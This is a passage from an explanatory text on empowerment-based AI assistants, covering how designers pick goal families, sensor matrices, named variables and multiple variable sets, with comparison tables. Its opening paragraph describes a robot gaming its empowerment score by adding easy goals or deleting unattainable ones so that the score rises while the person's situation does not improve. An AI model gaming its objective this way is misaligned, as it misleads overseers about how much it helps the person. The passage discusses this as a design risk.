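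A robot could also exploit its goal family, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn. Heitzig and Potham fear that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate sets of goals. How a robot could gain depends on the score. An unattainable goal adds nothing to individual power, so dropping it doesn't help, but adding or subdividing easy goals does. In contrast, dropping unattainable goals can raise the floor that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive from individual power. If a person can always attain two of four goals and never the others, the floor is about 0.21 bits. Deleting the two unattainable goals raises it to 1 bit, though the person's situation hasn't improved. A designer could guard against both kinds of exploitation by fixing the family before training and not letting the robot revise it.

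Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise in which the robot weights the goals by how likely the person is to hold them and updates the weights as it learns. Depending on how quickly it learns and forgets, the robot would behave more like an empowering agent or more like an ordinary assistant that infers goals. If the weights strongly favor some goals, a wrong guess could again do harm, which is what the first empowering assistants were meant to avoid.

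### Naming the variables

A designer can also list the variables to include. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* multiplies the full list of state variables by a sensor matrix that returns the chosen ones. If the matrix leaves the list unchanged, the result is empowerment over the full state.

In one experiment, an elastic tendon joined two pendulums, and each agent's matrix selected only its own angle. When one agent acted to raise the other's empowerment, the other reached the upright position over a much wider range of motor strengths, including some at which it couldn't do so alone. The designers had specified exactly which variable counted toward the other's empowerment.

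The researchers say the choice of sensor matters, and compare their flock with a 2019 simulation by Charlesworth and Turner. In the 2019 simulation, each agent tried to keep many different future views available on a simple artificial retina, and the agents stayed together and lined up. In the researchers' flock, each agent sought control over its own heading, and the agents split into two streams moving in opposite directions. The simulations also differ in the agents' actions and the methods of calculation, so the sensor may not explain all of the difference in behaviour. The researchers propose varying the sensor systematically to map how group behaviour changes.

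The entries in a matrix can also be weights, but doubling a variable's weight doesn't make it count twice as much. It doubles the variable's signal relative to a fixed amount of sensor noise, which adds at most 1 bit of empowerment. If the person already has precise control over the variable in every situation, the increase is nearly the same everywhere, so the assistant's choices barely change. To make one variable count twice as much as another, the designer would have to calculate empowerment over each separately and double one of the results. However, separate scores can count the same control twice. For example, a switch that works a lamp gives 1 bit for the lamp and another for its reflection in the window.

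The person could also make the list. Someone might tell a home assistant to protect their control over the doors, the heating and who can see their messages, and to ignore the carpet. This leaves the decision to the person it affects, and the list can include things they never perceive, such as which charity receives their gift. But people can't foresee everything they will care about. An assistant has no reason to protect a variable that isn't on the list, and may sacrifice it to give the person more control over one that is.

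### Reporting several variable sets

Designers can calculate the person's empowerment under several variable sets for each policy available to the assistant, then check whether the policies' ranking changes between sets. The scores for the flat where the wiring can power either the door locks or the hidden control are as follows.

| Variable set | Doors unlocked | Control connected |
|---|---|---|
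| Everything the assistant records | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| What the person can perceive | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Variables the person has listed (the doors) | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The disagreement is a reason for the designer to ask whether the person has any use for the control, but it isn't enough to answer the question. Record and perception also disagree for the donor who never hears back from the charities, and there the record is the better guide. An assistant could use the same test while running, acting when the rankings agree and asking the person when they don't.

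Agreement between sets of variables can also mislead. On the toggle board, the record and the person's senses both favour the switches over the rooms. Only a set that leaves out the switches would expose the mistake, and the designer has to think to include it. Designers should also choose the sets in advance, because someone who tries enough of them will probably find one that makes an assistant look good.

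All of these approaches rely on someone's judgement about what matters to the person, though it enters at different points.

| Approach | What fixes the variables | What the assistant needs to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | Whoever designed the software's data | Nothing beyond its own data | Extra detail can outweigh what matters |
| Actual senses | The person's body and thresholds | How the person perceives the world | Ignores unseen outcomes and rewards changes to displays |
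| Learned perception | Behaviour on known tasks | The tasks, and how a skilled person would do them | Can mistake other errors for errors of perception |
| Goal family | The designer, or a model of common human goals | How the person would pursue each goal | Depends on how finely the goals are divided, and a robot may exploit it |
| Named variables | The designer or the person | How the person's actions affect those variables | Leaves everything else unprotected |
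| Several sets | Nobody in advance, beyond the list of sets | Whatever each set requires | Shows disagreement but doesn't resolve it |
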